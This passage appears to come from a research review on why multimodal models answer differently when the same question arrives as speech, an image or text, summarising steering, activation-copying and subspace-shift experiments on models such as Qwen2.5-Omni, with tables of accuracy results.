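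The two shifts are equal in standard deviations but different in length. For Qwen2.5-Omni on the knowledge items, one standard deviation is 7.24 units in the answer subspace and 0.84 in the disagreement subspace, so a shift of 5 standard deviations in the answer subspace is about as long as a shift of 40 in the disagreement subspace. At these similar lengths, the answer shift changed 9% of the answers and the disagreement shift changed 1.5%. The answer directions still matter more, but the contrast is much smaller than the comparison at equal standard deviations suggests.

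Finally, for each of the six combinations, Cho and Park took 60 items for which the recording and the picture had led to the same answer. They shifted the answer subspace for one version or both. The table shows the range over the six combinations.

| Size of shift (standard deviations) | Items with disagreement, one version shifted (%) | Items with disagreement, both shifted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0–5 | 3–20 |
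| 5 | 0–22 | 8–33 |
| 10 | 2–87 | 18–55 |
| 20 | 37–100 | 7–60 |
| 40 | 77–100 | 5–25 |

The last row is the main result, but the setup roughly guarantees it. Two versions that share an answer will disagree if a shift changes only one of them, and will still agree if the same shift moves both to the next letter. The experiment confirms that the answer subspace can control the answer when the shift is large enough. It shows where disagreement appears in the model, but not why a recording and a picture of the same thing lead to different letters.

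The artificial shifts are also far larger than the differences that occur naturally. When the two versions of an item disagree, they are typically 2 to 3 standard deviations apart in the answer subspace. Shifting only one version by 2 standard deviations created disagreement on at most 5% of items, fewer than applying the same shift to both. Small shifts in both versions create disagreement because they sometimes change only one of the two answers.

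Natural disagreement therefore probably involves more than a shift along three directions at one position in one layer. Deleting the answer subspace changed at most 9 of 240 answers, which supports this. The model must still have had the information for its answer elsewhere, or recovered it in later layers.

These results are also hard to apply to mathematics, because the knowledge and spatial items involve no calculation and the models answered without written reasoning. In a long calculation, the first difference between the spoken and typed versions might be a misread number or a skipped step, hundreds of tokens before the final answer. The experiment can't detect either. Some of the natural disagreements may also be failures of perception.

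### Changes that restore correct answers

An intervention that corrects wrong answers is stronger evidence of a cause than one that creates disagreement. In the speech study, Hsu and colleagues merged similar speech vectors inside Qwen2.5-Omni, which shortened the input to about 56% of its original length. They compared this with changing the recording and with using a speech recogniser's transcript. The table covers the same 1,000 BBH problems.

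| Change | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers lost | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech vectors merged | 139 | 154 | −1.5 |
| Recording sped up by 20% | 151 | 129 | +2.2 |
| Pauses trimmed | 139 | 126 | +1.3 |
| Transcript instead of recording | 219 | 119 | +10.0 |

Merging vectors corrected the model's answers to 99 of the 233 problems it had solved only from text, but it also made some correct answers wrong, so counting only the corrections is misleading. Only the transcript clearly raised accuracy.

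In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave three image-and-text models matched tasks, including sums such as 56 + 14 presented as text or as an image. On average, only 18% of the model parts that mattered most for each version were shared between the two. When the researchers swapped parts between versions, those that process the question and produce the answer were largely interchangeable, but those that process the image or its text equivalent were not.

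Nikankin and colleagues also found that image vectors become similar to the matching text vectors only in the later layers. By then, few layers remain in which later positions in the input can use them. To test this, they copied the image vectors from a later layer back into an earlier one and resumed the model's computation from there. On average, this closed a third of the accuracy gap between images and text, without any training.

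This supports the idea that the model may produce useful image vectors too late, which is a more specific explanation than a general mismatch between modalities. REST's matching score can't detect this delay because it uses only the best-matching layer, whether or not the match comes early enough for the model to use. However, the copied vectors pass through some layers twice, so part of the gain may come from the extra processing.

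Some of the 2026 interventions concern different problems. *Beyond Text Following* (2026) examines audio models that ignore a recording when a text contradicts it. The researchers took cases that a model got right without the conflicting text and copied the vector at the answer position from that run into the run with the text. This restored the right answer 81% of the time on average. Copying the vectors at the recording's positions never restored it. If the recording comes before the text in the input, this is expected, because the text can't have changed those vectors. A vector copied from the answer position may already contain the answer, so the repair doesn't explain why the model followed the text.

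*Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) compares pictures and sentences that present the same fact, which contradicts what the model would normally expect. After fine-tuning, accuracy was 33.6 points lower with pictures than with sentences. With steering, which adds a chosen vector during processing, the gap was 15.6 points. The gap was largest where the fact was hard to see. On counting, the original accuracy was 60.4% with sentences and 2.8% with pictures, so misperception probably plays a large part in the gap.

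In *Nudging Hidden States*, Ieong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the intervention closest to spoken mathematics. They recorded a model's vectors on 100 competition problems in text, with and without a short prompt to reason step by step, and used the average difference as a direction associated with reasoning. They then added a small multiple of this direction in the last few layers while the model answered spoken questions. They chose the settings on a separate set of spoken problems. The table shows average accuracy on VoxEval's mathematics questions and a set of spoken science questions.

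| Accuracy (%) | No reasoning prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Prompt and text-based steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral Mini 3B | 47.5 | 50.7 | 52.8 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 31.1 | 57.9 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 48.8 | 77.7 | 78.5 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 31.0 | 31.5 | 35.9 |

Steering raised accuracy by an average of 2.5 points over the step-by-step prompt. Steering with a direction taken from spoken versions of the same problems added only 1.4 points. The backbone therefore seems to use some of the same directions for reasoning about text and speech. But the gains are uneven. Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy rose from 30.4% to 42.9% on elementary mathematics but fell from 27.4% to 20.0% on college mathematics. Ieong and colleagues don't report the effect on typed questions, so steering may have improved reasoning in general without narrowing the gap between text and speech.

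The prompt alone helped two of the models much more, raising Phi-4's accuracy by 26.8 points and Qwen2.5-Omni's by 28.9. With the prompt, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 83.0% on the spoken elementary questions and 79.9% on the high-school ones. Both scores are within two points of its original text model's scores on typed versions in Cui and colleagues' test. If the question sets are comparable, much of the drop in that test came from its prompting or response limits. On college mathematics, however, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 65.0% with the prompt, about 15 points below the text model.
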